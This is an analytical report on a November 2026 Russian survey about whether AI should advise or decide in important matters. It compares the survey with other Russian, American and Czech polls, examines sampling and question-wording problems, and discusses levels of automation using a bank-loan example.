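# Should AI advise or decide? The November 2026 survey of Russians and the evidence around it

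## What the survey asked and what it found

On 26 November 2026 the Russian bank Sber and the media company Rambler&Co published a survey of internet users about artificial intelligence. Of the respondents, 80% said that on important matters, such as medicine or finance, AI should help people but not make decisions for them. Another 13% would give AI the simple tasks and leave the hard ones to people. Only 2% would let AI decide on its own, provided it had passed a reliability check.

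Advisory AI offers options, a forecast or a recommendation and leaves the choice to a person. An automated decision takes effect without a person approving that particular case, as when a bank's software turns down a loan request and no employee looks at it. The final say is the power to accept or reject what the AI recommends before it takes effect. A doctor who reads a program's suggested diagnosis and then writes down a different one has the final say.

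### Who ran the survey, and how

Sber, which many outlets still call Sberbank, is Russia's largest bank and is state-controlled. It also builds AI, and its best-known language model is GigaChat. *Sberbank Summarized the Company’s Research Activities in 2025*, from the Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, a Russian AI industry alliance, lists among the year's results a GigaChat installation on the International Space Station and a robot named Green that runs on the same model.

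Rambler&Co is a media company with its own web portal, and it is probably not independent of Sber. Российская газета's *Анна Иванова назначена генеральным директором "Рамблер интернет-холдинга"* (2026) reports Anna Ivanova's appointment as head of Rambler's internet holding in October 2026 and quotes Tatyana Dobrokhvalova, a senior vice president of Sber who runs its entertainment business, welcoming it. That suggests Sber has some part in running Rambler, though an appointment notice doesn't establish who holds the shares. Dobrokhvalova praised the Rambler portal because it works through a language model, so users ask a question and get a finished answer instead of searching. Both sponsors therefore have AI products to promote, and neither is a polling institute.

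The survey's results came out on 26 November, the opening day of AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow. Актуальные комментарии's *Международная конференция по искусственному интеллекту AI Journey 2026* (2026) lists society as the theme of that day, business as the theme of 27 November and science as the theme of 28 November. The conference is prominent enough that Vladimir Putin and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, both attended, according to Коммерсантъ's *Путин и Токаев приехали на конференцию Сбербанка по искусственному интеллекту* (2026). The sponsors described the survey as one from the run-up to the conference, although only the fieldwork took place then.

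Several outlets ran the results that day. The business news agency ПРАЙМ published *Опрос показал, сколько россиян считают, что ИИ должен давать советы* (2026) at 07:57 Moscow time. The technology site CNews followed at 12:54 with *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026). The fullest report, *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026), appeared at 14:05 on В городе N, a regional news site in Nizhny Novgorod. The three reports share most of their sentences, and CNews credits its text to Sberbank's representatives, so they amount to one source, the sponsors' own account of their poll.

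According to that account, the survey was titled "Neural networks and society: benefit, trust and skills". It ran from 13 to 18 November 2026 on Rambler&Co's sites, and more than 2,000 internet users took part. This looks like an opt-in poll, which is open to anyone who chooses to take part, so each person's chance of being included is unknown. Percentages from such a poll describe the people who answered and can't be assumed to represent the whole country. The published text gives answers and percentages, but not the wording of the questions or a breakdown by age, sex or region.

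### The results

The survey covered six subjects. The right-hand column adds up the percentages that the sponsors reported for each.

| Subject | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role in important matters | Help people but not decide for them 80%; simple tasks to AI, hard ones to people 13%; AI may decide alone if its reliability has passed a check 2% | 95% |
| Effect of AI on daily life over five years | Life will get harder 43%; some everyday things will get more convenient "more than a quarter"; more marked improvements 13% | over 81% |
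| What would raise trust in AI | A live specialist within reach at any moment 37%; AI that explains the reasons for its answers 25%; published results of independent checks 24%; developers who speak openly about how their models work and improve 14% | 100% |
| Where AI will do most good | Science 30%; medicine, through faster and more accurate diagnosis 27%; cities and transport 13%; ecology 12%; cultural heritage 10%; education 8% | 100% |
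| Most wanted use | Automating routine tasks and processes 43%; analysing data and preparing reports 24%; working with texts 13%; making images, video and presentations 10%; programming 10% | 100% |
| Preferred way to learn about AI | Free online courses and video lessons 32%; on one's own 26%; programmes at work or in college 19%; conferences such as AI Journey 12%; classes in libraries, public service centres or centres for older people 11% | 100% |

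Four of the six rows add up to exactly 100%. So respondents almost certainly had to pick one answer each, and either the questionnaire had no "none of these" option or the sponsors excluded such replies before calculating the shares.

On the trust question, 37% put a live specialist first, but the other 63% may want one too. Likewise, the 24% who chose independent checks may not be the only ones who want them. The listed answers also leave out anyone whose trust nothing would raise. This problem is more serious in the learning question. The sponsors concluded that most participants want to improve their AI skills, but every listed answer is a way of learning, so a respondent with no wish to learn about neural networks might well have ticked "on one's own".

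Unlike the other rows, the row on AI's role is missing 5% of the answers. These respondents could have been unsure, or they could want no AI in medicine or finance at all, a view that none of the three reported answers covers. Even if all of them favoured machine decisions, that group would grow only from 2% to 7%, which wouldn't change the main result.

The sponsors called opinion on the five-year outlook mixed, which seems fair. The two hopeful answers total more than 38%, while 43% expect life to get harder. The Russian word in that answer, *slozhneye*, can also mean "more complicated", so some of the 43% may have expected more complexity, such as extra passwords and chatbots, rather than more hardship. Up to 19% gave some other answer, perhaps that little would change.

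When respondents named the use of AI they most wanted, automating routine work came first by a wide margin. Automating a process usually means that nobody approves each step. The 80% answer is compatible with this because it covers only important matters. Someone can want AI to sort invoices unsupervised and still want a human doctor to choose the treatment.

### What the 80% agreed to

*В городе N* and *CNews* both ran headlines that 80% of Russians think AI should advise a person and not decide for them, and ПРАЙМ's headline also has AI giving advice. But the survey answer, as all three print it, is that AI should "help" a person, which is broader. A program that types up a doctor's notes or gathers a patient's old test results helps without advising anyone. It's quite possible that most of the 80% would welcome recommendations too (27% of all respondents thought medicine would gain the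 most, through better diagnosis), but the survey doesn't establish that. It does establish that they ruled out AI making the decision.

The 13% who chose the second answer bring the share of respondents who leave the hard decisions to people to 93%, which is more telling than the 80% alone. But the Russian word *resheniye* in that answer means both "decision" and "solution", and with "tasks" it most naturally means solving them. So the 13% were dividing up work between AI, which does the easy part by itself, and people, who do the difficult part. They differ from the 80% in what they would let AI do on the easy part, and in medicine or finance somebody still has to decide which cases are easy.

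Only the 2% answer mentions reliability. In the separate question on trust, nearly a quarter of respondents said that published independent checks would do most to raise their trust, but hardly anyone considered a passed check enough to let AI decide. The two questions are too different to compare strictly, and the 2% answer doesn't specify who does the checking. Still, most people seem to see proof of reliability as a reason to listen to AI more closely but not to let it decide.

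A year earlier, the same sponsors ran a far larger poll on the same platforms. Between 23 and 30 October 2025, 130,000 users took part, and 75% treated AI recommendations as advice, knowing that AI can be wrong, according to TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life* (2025). Of that group, 28%, or about 21% of all respondents, were willing to delegate "algorithmic tasks" to AI. The 75% and the later 80% don't establish a trend, because the 2025 answer describes how people treat a recommendation they receive, while the 2026 answer is about the role AI ought to have. Someone could be skeptical of every chatbot's suggestion and still be happy for a bank to approve small loans by machine. Only one in four respondents in 2025 used AI in daily life even occasionally, so many were describing an attitude they had rarely had a chance to act on.

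### From advice to decision in one loan application

The survey offered three positions, but real systems vary more than that. Suppose a customer asks a bank for a loan, and the bank decides using credit scoring, which estimates from data how likely a borrower is to repay. The bank could use AI in this process in at least four ways.

In the most limited arrangement, the AI only supplies information. It collects the applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates the chance of default at, say, 6%. A loan officer reads the file and decides whether to approve the loan, without a recommendation from the software.

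One step further, the AI recommends and a person chooses. The screen now shows "refuse" or "grant half the sum", and the officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. The value of having the final say depends on how the officer uses it. An officer who accepts a refusal based on an obvious typing error in the applicant's income shows over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong and one could have noticed. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgement to a machine's even when the machine is at least as accurate.

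In the next arrangement, the AI acts unless a person objects. The refusal goes out at five o'clock, and the officer has until then to stop it. This might work much like a recommendation if there are two applications a day, but if there are four hundred, most refusals will go out without the officer reading them.

Finally, the AI can act alone. The customer gets an answer on the phone within a minute, and no employee sees the application. Sber itself seems to work mostly this way. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, said AI makes 99.9% of all decisions in the bank's dealings with individuals, as reported in Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026).

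Engineers have had a scale for this since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a report on how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. Their levels of automation run from 1 to 10. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated them in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), roughly as follows:

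- At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
- From level 7 up it acts without waiting, and the levels differ in what the human learns about it. The computer always reports back at level 7, reports if asked at level 8 and reports if it sees fit at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

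The 2000 paper added that a task has four stages, which can be automated to different levels. They are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This covers the officer who gets only a default estimate, since the analysis is highly automated and the choice is not automated at all. The paper's first test for how far to automate was the effect on the people who work with the system, such as whether they stop paying attention. Its later tests included how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be. Both appear in the survey's answers, seriousness as "important matters" and reliability as the condition that the 2% attached.

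On this scale an automated decision begins at level 6, the first level at which a case can go through without anyone approving it. The answer chosen by 80% clearly permits levels 2 to 5 and excludes the top of the scale. Level 6 is harder to place. One could say that AI hasn't decided *for* anybody, because the officer can still reject its refusal, but when the officer is too busy to check, AI has made the decision. The 13% would presumably want different levels for different loans, perhaps letting AI decide on a small credit limit but having a person decide on a mortgage.

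Even the most popular way of raising trust, access to a live specialist at any moment, fits more than one of these arrangements. The specialist could be the officer who approves each loan, or someone on a helpline whom the customer calls after being refused. In the second case, the customer can complain to a person, but the decision is still automated.

The survey also doesn't specify who the "person" is that AI should help. ПРАЙМ's summary refers to "users", which suggests someone asking a chatbot whether to see a doctor or where to put their savings. The decision belongs to that user, and the worry is that AI will take it away. But the decision on a loan belongs to the bank, not the applicant, and automation replaces the loan officer. A respondent who pictured a patient with a chatbot and one who pictured a radiologist with a program that reads scans could both have ticked the 80% answer,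 though the first would have wanted the patient to have the final say and the second the radiologist.

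## How well the figure describes Russians in general

ПРАЙМ reported that about 80% of "residents of Russia" think AI should only advise, though only visitors to Rambler's websites took part in the survey. Most other Russians probably agree, but showing this requires better surveys.

### Why 2,000 Rambler readers can't stand for the country

Pollsters who want to describe a whole population usually draw a probability sample. They pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all the phone numbers in use. Because only chance determines who gets in, they can calculate how far off the result is likely to be. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the usual 95% margin of error is

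1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 0.8 and *n* at 2,000, the margin of error is 1.75 percentage points. If pollsters drew 100 such samples, about 95 would give a result within that margin of the true figure.

That margin doesn't apply to the Sber poll, because its respondents weren't a random sample. More respondents wouldn't have helped. The same formula gives a margin of about a quarter of a point for the sponsors' 2025 poll of 130,000 people, but if Rambler's readers differ from other Russians by ten points, a poll of that size is still wrong by ten points.

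Russians who don't use the internet, or who get their news and email from sites other than Rambler, could not take part. Many Rambler visitors must have ignored the questionnaire. Those who answered probably have stronger feelings about neural networks than those who didn't, though the feelings could be enthusiasm or irritation.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that people like the respondents make up 40% of Russian adults, and that the other 60% of adults agree with the advice-only answer at a rate of 60% instead of 80%. The national figure is then

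0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 32% + 36% = 68%

If 90% of Russians who don't read Rambler agreed, the national figure would be 86%. The view would lose its majority only if fewer than 30% of them held it, which seems unlikely because they would have to differ hugely from Rambler's readers. So a majority seems likely, but the poll leaves its size very uncertain.

Pollsters can partly correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If women over 60 make up 16% of adults but only 8% of respondents, each of their answers counts double. The sponsors do not mention weighting in their account. Even with weighting, older Rambler readers who chose to answer a poll about AI would represent pensioners who have never used a chatbot and may have different views.

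It isn't clear in which direction Rambler's readers differ. VTsIOM, Russia's state-owned polling organisation, found in July 2026 that 64% of internet users expected AI to do them personally more good than harm over the next three to five years, and 19% expected more harm, according to Вести.Ру's *Большая часть населения России поддерживает развитие ИИ* (2026). In the Sber poll, more people expected life to get harder than to improve. Rambler's respondents might be gloomier than the average Russian internet user, or the gap might come from the questions, since AI can make life more complicated and still do more good than harm. Rambler&Co's own poll of internet users that same month doesn't suggest gloom, though. According to the headline of CNews' *Исследование Rambler&Co* (2026), 89% of Russians had a positive experience of using neural networks in everyday life.

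That headline, too, describes a website's respondents as "Russians", as the Russian press routinely does. РИА Новости's *Исследование: почти половина россиян готова обращаться к ИИ за помощью* (2026) reported, from the July Rambler poll, that almost half of Russians were ready to ask AI assistants for advice and explanations of difficult subjects. Вести.Ру put "most of the population" in its headline about VTsIOM's 64%, although the respondents were internet users talking about their own benefit.

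### What the question left out

The sponsors asked about medicine and finance together, as examples of important matters, so even a perfect sample could not show how Russians' views differ between the two. Someone who wants a doctor to choose every treatment but would happily let an app move money into a savings account had to give one answer for both.

VTsIOM asked about money separately in a survey of 1,301 adults on 25 and 26 August 2026. Вести.Ру's *Опрос: меньше 10% россиян готовы доверять важные финансовые решения ИИ* (2026) reports that 9% were ready to turn to AI when making important financial decisions, such as buying a home, repaying a loan early or investing. Another 15% would let AI handle regular operations such as paying bills and topping up savings, which is consistent with the Sber finding that some respondents would leave simple tasks to AI. In the VTsIOM survey, 67% thought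 they managed their money better than a neural network would.

The 9% figure is easy to misread because the headline refers to people "entrusting" decisions to AI, while the text refers to them turning to it when they decide, which could mean only asking for advice. If so, most Russians don't want even advice from AI on their biggest financial choices. Yet in the same survey, 44% said they would ask AI to explain financial terms and documents, and 36% would ask it for an additional assessment of a financial decision. Asking for an additional assessment is hard to distinguish from turning to AI when deciding, but it got four times as much support. Some of that gap must come from the word "important", and some from how VTsIOM phrased the options.

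The survey also had no answer for people who want no AI in these matters at all. Such an answer can be very popular when a poll offers it. In October 2026 the social network Odnoklassniki and the science portal Nauka Mail asked more than 2,700 visitors to the portal about AI in private messages. According to Lenta.ru's *Россияне оценили уровень доверия к ИИ* (2026), 34% accepted AI that corrects or improves their text, and 10% accepted sending a message that AI had written, as long as they checked it first. Fewer than 1% accepted fully automatic replies. But 47% wanted people to write their messages without any AI, slightly more than the 44% who accepted help in either form. Lenta.ru nonetheless summed up the poll as showing that Russians see AI as an assistant under human control.

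If the answer chosen by 47% had not been on the list, many of them would presumably have chosen the corrections, and AI help would have looked overwhelmingly popular. A private message is more intimate than a loan application, so the 47% doesn't carry over to finance or medicine. VTsIOM's finding that 9% of Russians oppose using AI anywhere is a better guide. In the Sber poll, these people could only skip the question or choose the cautious answer, "help but not decide". The 80% therefore probably includes some who don't want the help. They would still agree that AI shouldn't decide, so that half of the answer is more reliable.

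### The closest match: VTsIOM's 82%

The 9% comes from a VTsIOM survey that is also the best check on the Sber result. VTsIOM's *Этика искусственного интеллекта* (2026), published on 27 July, reports that most Russians see AI as an assistant that offers options, while the decision should stay with a person. iXBT.com's *ВЦИОМ: треть россиян не верит в способность ИИ принимать этичные решения* (2026) gives the number: in matters of life and health, 82% saw AI only as a support tool that may offer options but not replace a person in the final decision.

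This is closer to advisory AI than the Sber answer was, and it explicitly mentions the final decision. But iXBT.com, a technology news site, was paraphrasing VTsIOM and made at least one mistake. It dates an earlier result on labelling AI content to the previous year, while VTsIOM dates it to 2024. The paraphrase also doesn't make clear whether people chose the 82% answer from a list or agreed with a statement that the interviewer read out. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the second method would probably have produced a higher figure.

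VTsIOM's sampling is much better than a website poll's. *Opinion Monitoring* (Smak, Yushkina and colleagues, 2026), a digest of VTsIOM's surveys from January and February 2026, describes two methods. In one, interviewers phone 1,600 adults drawn at random from the complete list of landline and mobile numbers in use in Russia. In the other, people answer online, but VTsIOM recruits them for its panel through random phone calls, so nobody can join just by visiting a website. VTsIOM then weights the answers by each person's chance of selection and by social characteristics. It puts the maximum sampling error at 2.5 to 3.1 points.

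The July survey presumably used one of these methods. With 1,600 respondents, the formula above gives a margin of 1.9 points for a result of 82%, before any allowance for weighting. The national figure for VTsIOM's question would then be around 80 to 84%.

The two polls had different sponsors and found people in very different ways, yet their results were only two points apart. The close match is partly luck, because the questions differed slightly: VTsIOM asked about life and health but left out money. Still, if Rambler's readers were very different from other Russians on this subject, a gap of 20 or 30 points would have been more likely. The agreement makes it much more believable that a large majority of Russians want a person to have the final say, at least in medicine.

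VTsIOM also asked whether AI could make decisions in line with ethical and moral norms. Only 6% thought it could do so today. 33% thought it never would, according to Российская газета's *Никакой морали. Треть россиян не верят, что ИИ способен на этичные решения* (2026). The newspaper quotes VTsIOM's Oleg Mavrin as saying that eight in ten don't believe algorithms can act ethically. Subtracting the third who rule it out forever leaves close to half of Russians, who seem to think AI can't do it now but might learn to. These people might insist less on a human final say as AI improves.

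One reason Mavrin gave is that AI can't bear responsibility for the consequences of its decisions, which would still be true if models improved. VTsIOM's percentages don't show how many respondents had this in mind. This reason would help explain why so few Sber respondents accepted a reliability check as sufficient, since even a reliable program can't be held accountable for its mistakes.

### Other surveys of Russians

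Older and narrower surveys asked about the choice between people and machines in other settings. The Higher School of Economics in Moscow (HSE) asked about it in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Life.ru's *Пользуются, но не доверяют* (2026) reports that the film site Kino Mail and the online cinema Start asked about AI running a city. VTsIOM has twice repeated questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute. bizon.ru reports the results on medicine, and VTsIOM's *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* (2026) covers AI in society and politics. In a separate research programme, Sber's Laboratory of Neuroscience and Human Behaviour has studied attitudes to AI for six years, according to CNews' *Лаборатория нейронаук «Сбера»: как изменилось отношение россиян к ИИ за 6 лет* (2026). *Отношение к ИИ. Более 80% россиян поддерживают его развитие* (2026),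 in Аргументы и факты, gives the programme's main result.

| Sponsor | Date and respondents | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTsIOM | Published 27 July 2026; Russians | AI's role in matters of life and health | Only a support tool, with a person making the final decision: 82% |
| VTsIOM | 25–26 August 2026; 1,301 adults | Readiness to turn to AI when making important financial decisions | Ready: 9% |
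| VTsIOM | 8 October, in 2023 or later; 1,600 adults by phone | Feelings if a doctor relied on AI to diagnose illness and recommend treatment | Uncomfortable 49%, comfortable 40% |
| VTsIOM | Published 22 June 2026; internet users, online | AI in governing the country | Would not allow it: 59% |
| HSE | August 2021; 2,007 adults in 43 regions | Who should make the final decision on civil issues in future, a person or an AI system | A person: 85% |
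| Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail | October 2026; over 2,700 people on the Nauka Mail portal | AI in private messages | No AI 47%, fully automatic replies under 1% |
| Kino Mail and Start | Published 17 November 2026; nearly 6,000 people | Letting AI run a city, even if it did so better than a person | Against: 77% |
| Sber's laboratory | Published 24 July 2026; Russians | AI's development | In favour: over 80% |

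The report on the survey about doctors gives a day in October but not the year. It compares the results with American figures that Pew published in February 2023, so the earliest possible date is October 2023.

HSE's question gave examples of "civil issues", including decisions on public service and tax websites and automatic grading in a student's digital profile. Of the respondents, 85% wanted people to have the last word, even though these issues are more mundane than a cancer diagnosis and respondents might have been expected to care less about who handles them. But HSE let them choose only between a person and an AI system, with no option for someone who would give routine tax matters to a machine and appeals to an official. Such an option would probably have lowered the 85% figure.

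The city question is the most revealing because it assumes that AI would do the job better, yet 77% still refused. Doubt about accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless respondents didn't accept the premise, and some probably didn't. Asked what worried them about AI, the same respondents most often named false information (38%). But 52% thought a neural network could be more objective than a person in some disputes. This poll also appears to be opt-in, so it would have the same weakness as Sber's.

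VTsIOM's June figure for governing the country, 59%, is well below the 77% for a city, even though handing over a country would be a bigger step. The most likely reason is that the city question was about letting AI *run* the city, while VTsIOM's was about allowing AI *in* the running of the country. That could include software that drafts reports for a minister, which some of VTsIOM's respondents may have found acceptable.

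In the Kino Mail poll, each person may well have picked the one thing they would be least willing to hand over to an algorithm. Life.ru reports that 25% would refuse to trust an algorithm with choosing a partner, 24% with important life decisions, 21% with health and 18% with personal finances, which adds up to 88%. If people did pick only one, the 21% are those who put health first, and the other four in five would not necessarily let AI handle their health. The low figures for health and finances would then not have to conflict with the other evidence, as they seem to.

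The survey about doctors is compatible with the 80%, but it shows that some Russians are uneasy about AI even when a human has the final say. A doctor who relies on AI to diagnose an illness still signs off on the treatment, so the AI is only advising, which is roughly what most Sber respondents said they wanted. Yet 49% of Russians would feel uncomfortable with this, and 40% comfortable. Perhaps respondents took "relying" to mean that the doctor had stopped thinking for himself. Many people may also accept AI advice in general but feel uneasy about it when they are the patient.

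Despite this unease, 40% of Russians in the same survey thought AI diagnosis would improve patients' health, while 17% thought it would worsen it. On medical errors, 44% expected fewer and 16% expected more. So discomfort with a doctor who relies on AI can't simply be a belief that the AI will be wrong. Americans were more worried, with 60% saying they would be uncomfortable and 33% expecting worse health, though almost the same share as in Russia (38%) expected better health.

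The June comparison has a similar pattern. Among internet users, 21% of Russians and 10% of Americans felt enthusiastic about the spread of AI, and 41% of Russians and 25% of Americans rated its benefits to society as high. But 60% of the Americans ruled out AI in governing the country, one point away from the Russian figure. Russians' greater enthusiasm for the technology evidently didn't make them more willing to give it political power.

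According to Sber's laboratory, more than 80% of Russians support AI's development. That isn't evidence against the advice-only result, because people can want better AI and still want a doctor to decide. It's also unclear what the figure measures. The Аргументы и факты page that reports it has one headline saying that over 80% support AI's development and another saying that over 80% consider AI useful. Someone who finds a chatbot useful for writing letters may not want companies to build a more powerful one. Sber's commercial interest in AI is another reason to see the question's wording and the sample before relying on the figure.

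### Age and experience with AI

The mix of people in a poll could matter a good deal, because young people and heavy users of AI differ from everyone else on related questions. In VTsIOM's survey about money, 17% of people aged 18 to 29 would turn to AI for important financial decisions, compared with 9% overall. The share was 21% both among experienced users of neural networks and among people who pay for an AI subscription. HSE found in 2021 that young people and people with high incomes leaned more towards technology when asked who should have the last word.

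The ethics survey found that 19% of Russians would use AI everywhere, with higher shares among men (24%) and millennials (27 to 29%). This suggests that the most enthusiastic group isn't necessarily the youngest, but it doesn't mean that these respondents would let AI decide everywhere.

Experienced users were more than twice as open to AI in big financial decisions as Russians in general, but nearly four in five of them didn't say they would turn to it. A poll with too many young, experienced users would therefore overstate openness to AI, but not enough to make it look like the majority view. If the Sber survey had too many such users, the share of all Russians who accept automated decisions might be even lower than the reported 2%.

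Including more people who rarely use the internet could shift the result in a different way, probably by lowering the share who want AI to "help" and raising the share who want it kept out. When VTsIOM asked in early 2026 whether people would replace a follow-up visit to the doctor with a remote appointment, 49% leaned towards agreeing and 44% towards refusing. Smak and colleagues report that half of those over 60 and half of rural residents were opposed, and that some of those who refused said they don't use the internet. The remote appointment would have been with a human doctor. If half of older people reject even that, a fair number might reject AI in medicine whether it decides or only advises.

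### Why 85, 82 and 80 don't make a trend

The HSE, VTsIOM and Sber surveys asked different questions, so the fall from 85% in 2021 to 82% in July 2026 and 80% in November is not good evidence that Russians are gradually getting used to machines that decide. HSE asked about tax websites and school grades, VTsIOM about life and health, and Sber about medicine or finance. HSE offered a straight choice between person and machine, while Sber also let people choose to give simple tasks to AI and hard ones to humans. Adding the 13% who took that option would put the Sber figure at 93%, making the overall change since 2021 a rise.

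Russians' general attitude to AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved enormously. In both years, VTsIOM asked comparable samples of 1,600 people where AI belongs, and 67% wanted it only in some areas of life. Support for using it everywhere went from 18% to 19%, and opposition to using it anywhere went from 11% to 9%. Sampling error alone could account for changes of that size.

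The share of Russians who want labels on products, images and decisions made with AI rose from 69% in 2023 to 73% in 2024 and 77% in 2026. With samples that big, an eight-point rise is too large to be due to chance. It suggests that Russians increasingly want to know when AI is involved, including when it has made a decision about them. It doesn't show whether they have become more or less willing to accept such a decision.

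An even better method is to survey the same people again, because researchers can then see whether individuals changed their minds rather than infer it from two different samples. The research company ROMIR and HSE's School of Communications did this in their study of attitudes to information technology. The second wave, described in ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic*, included 81.2% of the respondents from the first. Nobody seems to have asked the same people twice whether AI should advise or decide.

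### Can one trust polls in Russia?

The figure describes Russians in general only if they tell pollsters what they think. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, critics have argued that many don't, because saying the wrong thing about the war can lead to prosecution. Frightened people may refuse to be interviewed or give the answer that seems safest. VTsIOM is also state-owned, which may make some people more careful about what they tell it. The Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, replied in 2022 that people were agreeing to its interviews about as often as before the war. This is evidence against a surge in refusals, but the people who take part may still be hiding their views.

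Questions about AI are much less dangerous than questions about the war, and it's hard to see why anyone would be afraid to say they want a human doctor in charge. If one answer seems more loyal to the government, it's probably enthusiasm for AI. Вести.Ру reported in July that the government had redrafted its AI bill to move from strict supervision towards stimulating the industry. Fear of the authorities would then make Russians sound keener on AI than they are, and VTsIOM's 82% would be, if anything, too low.

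Ordinary polling problems are a bigger concern here than fear. Calling random phone numbers doesn't give a random sample of opinions if most people hang up, and those who distrust unknown callers may well distrust machines too. VTsIOM acknowledges this, and Smak and colleagues note that question wording and circumstances during fieldwork can bias the results in addition to sampling error. The margin of about two points around the 82% is therefore a minimum, and the real uncertainty is probably several points larger.

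## What people in other countries say

Americans and Czechs also overwhelmingly reject AI that makes important decisions by itself, so the Russian result isn't peculiar to Russia. Support for AI as a helper depends much more on the questionnaire. About half of Americans choose to keep AI out of such decisions altogether when a survey offers that option.

### Hiring, loans and parole in the United States

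The closest match to the Sber survey is the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys that Rutgers University leads. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the researchers questioned 5,154 US adults about AI's role in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on these matters without human supervision. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% wanted AI to have no role.

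That left far fewer people in the middle position than in Russia, where 80% chose it. About a third (34%) would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would for parole.

Americans therefore seem less than half as likely as Russians to want AI to advise. But adding the 34% who want it to advise on hiring to the 45–54% who want no AI gives 79% to 88% who want a person to decide, with or without AI's help. The same calculation for parole gives 71% to 80%. So roughly as many Americans as Russians want a person to decide. They differ much more on whether AI should help, but Sber's respondents apparently could not answer that it shouldn't.

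Many of the Americans who want no AI in these decisions have used it themselves. In the same survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool. Even if the other 28% all wanted no AI in these decisions, at least 17% of Americans must have used it and still want to keep it out. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things".

Nine percent of Russians told VTsIOM that they oppose AI everywhere. Probably at least that share of Sber respondents would have chosen "no AI" if they could, because even people who like AI in general can object to it in a particular decision.

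The Rutgers sample is better than Sber's but still not a probability sample. The market research company PureSpectrum recruited respondents online and filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers, also accounting for education and internet use. People who join online panels may still be unusually comfortable with technology. In this survey, 27% used AI every day. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on a probability-based panel, put the share who used it "almost every day" at 16% in June and July and 22% in the spring. If the Rutgers sample has too many heavy users, Americans as a whole are probably no more willing to let AI decide than the Rutgers respondents were.

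### Three sets of answers

A Czech survey used a scale much like the American one but covered a wider range of subjects. In March and April 2026, CVVM, a public opinion centre at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asked people whether AI should be absent, assist people or work completely independently in each of several areas. CVVM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that Czechs mostly said it should be absent or assist people.

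| Position | Sber, Russia | Rutgers, United States | CVVM, Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Not among the reported answers | 45–54%, depending on the decision | From 8% for extreme weather forecasts to 60% for governing the state |
| AI helps, a person decides | 80% | 34% for hiring, 26% for parole | One of the two most common positions |
| Simple tasks to AI, hard ones to people | 13% | Not reported | Not reported |
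| AI decides or works alone | 2%, if its reliability has passed a check | Under 10% | A small share |

Most people who choose a "no AI" option would probably choose "help" if that option weren't offered, because respondents who are happy for AI to decide can say so on all three scales. That would explain why the second row of the table varies so much and the last row so little.

Still, the missing option may not explain the whole gap between 80% in Russia and 34% in the United States. The American questions were about decisions an institution makes about a person. Sber asked about AI "helping people", and some respondents probably thought of a patient or saver consulting a chatbot. A better test would give half of a sample Sber's answer options and the other half the same options plus "no AI at all", with everything else identical.

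Czechs' views on using AI varied widely by subject, even though the survey offered the same answer options each time. Only 14% wanted no AI in developing new medicines and 16% in identifying criminal suspects, but 51% wanted none in matters of faith and 49% in choosing a partner on a dating app. CVVM describes the areas of strongest rejection as political, personal or value-based. The areas of weakest rejection are technical, and in some of them people can also catch mistakes. For example, a new drug goes through trials before doctors prescribe it, and detectives can check whether a suspect has an alibi.

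Parole is also part of criminal justice, yet around half of Americans want no AI in it. National differences might explain some of this. But Czechs might well object to AI in parole too, because a wrong parole decision may keep someone in prison for another year, whereas detectives can cross a wrong name off a list of suspects.

Sixty percent of Czechs want no AI involved in governing the country, which matches the shares of Americans and Russian internet users who ruled it out in the Pew and VTsIOM surveys. Ipsos (2025) reported that eight in ten Czechs would feel uneasy with an AI as mayor or prime minister, and about as many with an AI as their boss. University graduates tended to be more uneasy than others, so a lack of education doesn't explain the reluctance.

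CVVM's sample was small but relatively good. According to a companion release (CVVM, 2026), 1,031 people over 15 answered online or in person. They belong to a standing panel that *The Czech Public's Perception of the Ethical Aspects of Meat Production* (CVVM, 2026) describes as probabilistic. With a sample of that size, the margin of error around the 60% is about three points.

### Loans, savings and fraud

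Sber asked about medicine and finance together, but Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, asked only about finance. For Consumer Reports, NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,073 adults in September and October 2025. According to the *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 20% would be at least somewhat comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgages, and 46% would be very uncomfortable. For AI that sets the interest rate on a loan, 33% would be at least somewhat comfortable.

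But 62% were comfortable with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes the account if necessary. Freezing an account is an automated decision if no employee approves it first, and it can leave a customer unable to pay for things. People may accept it because it protects their money and the bank can reverse it. Speed also matters, since a thief could empty the account before an employee finished reading the alert. So at least some of the resistance to automated decisions depends on what the decision does, and a general question about "important matters" can't show this.

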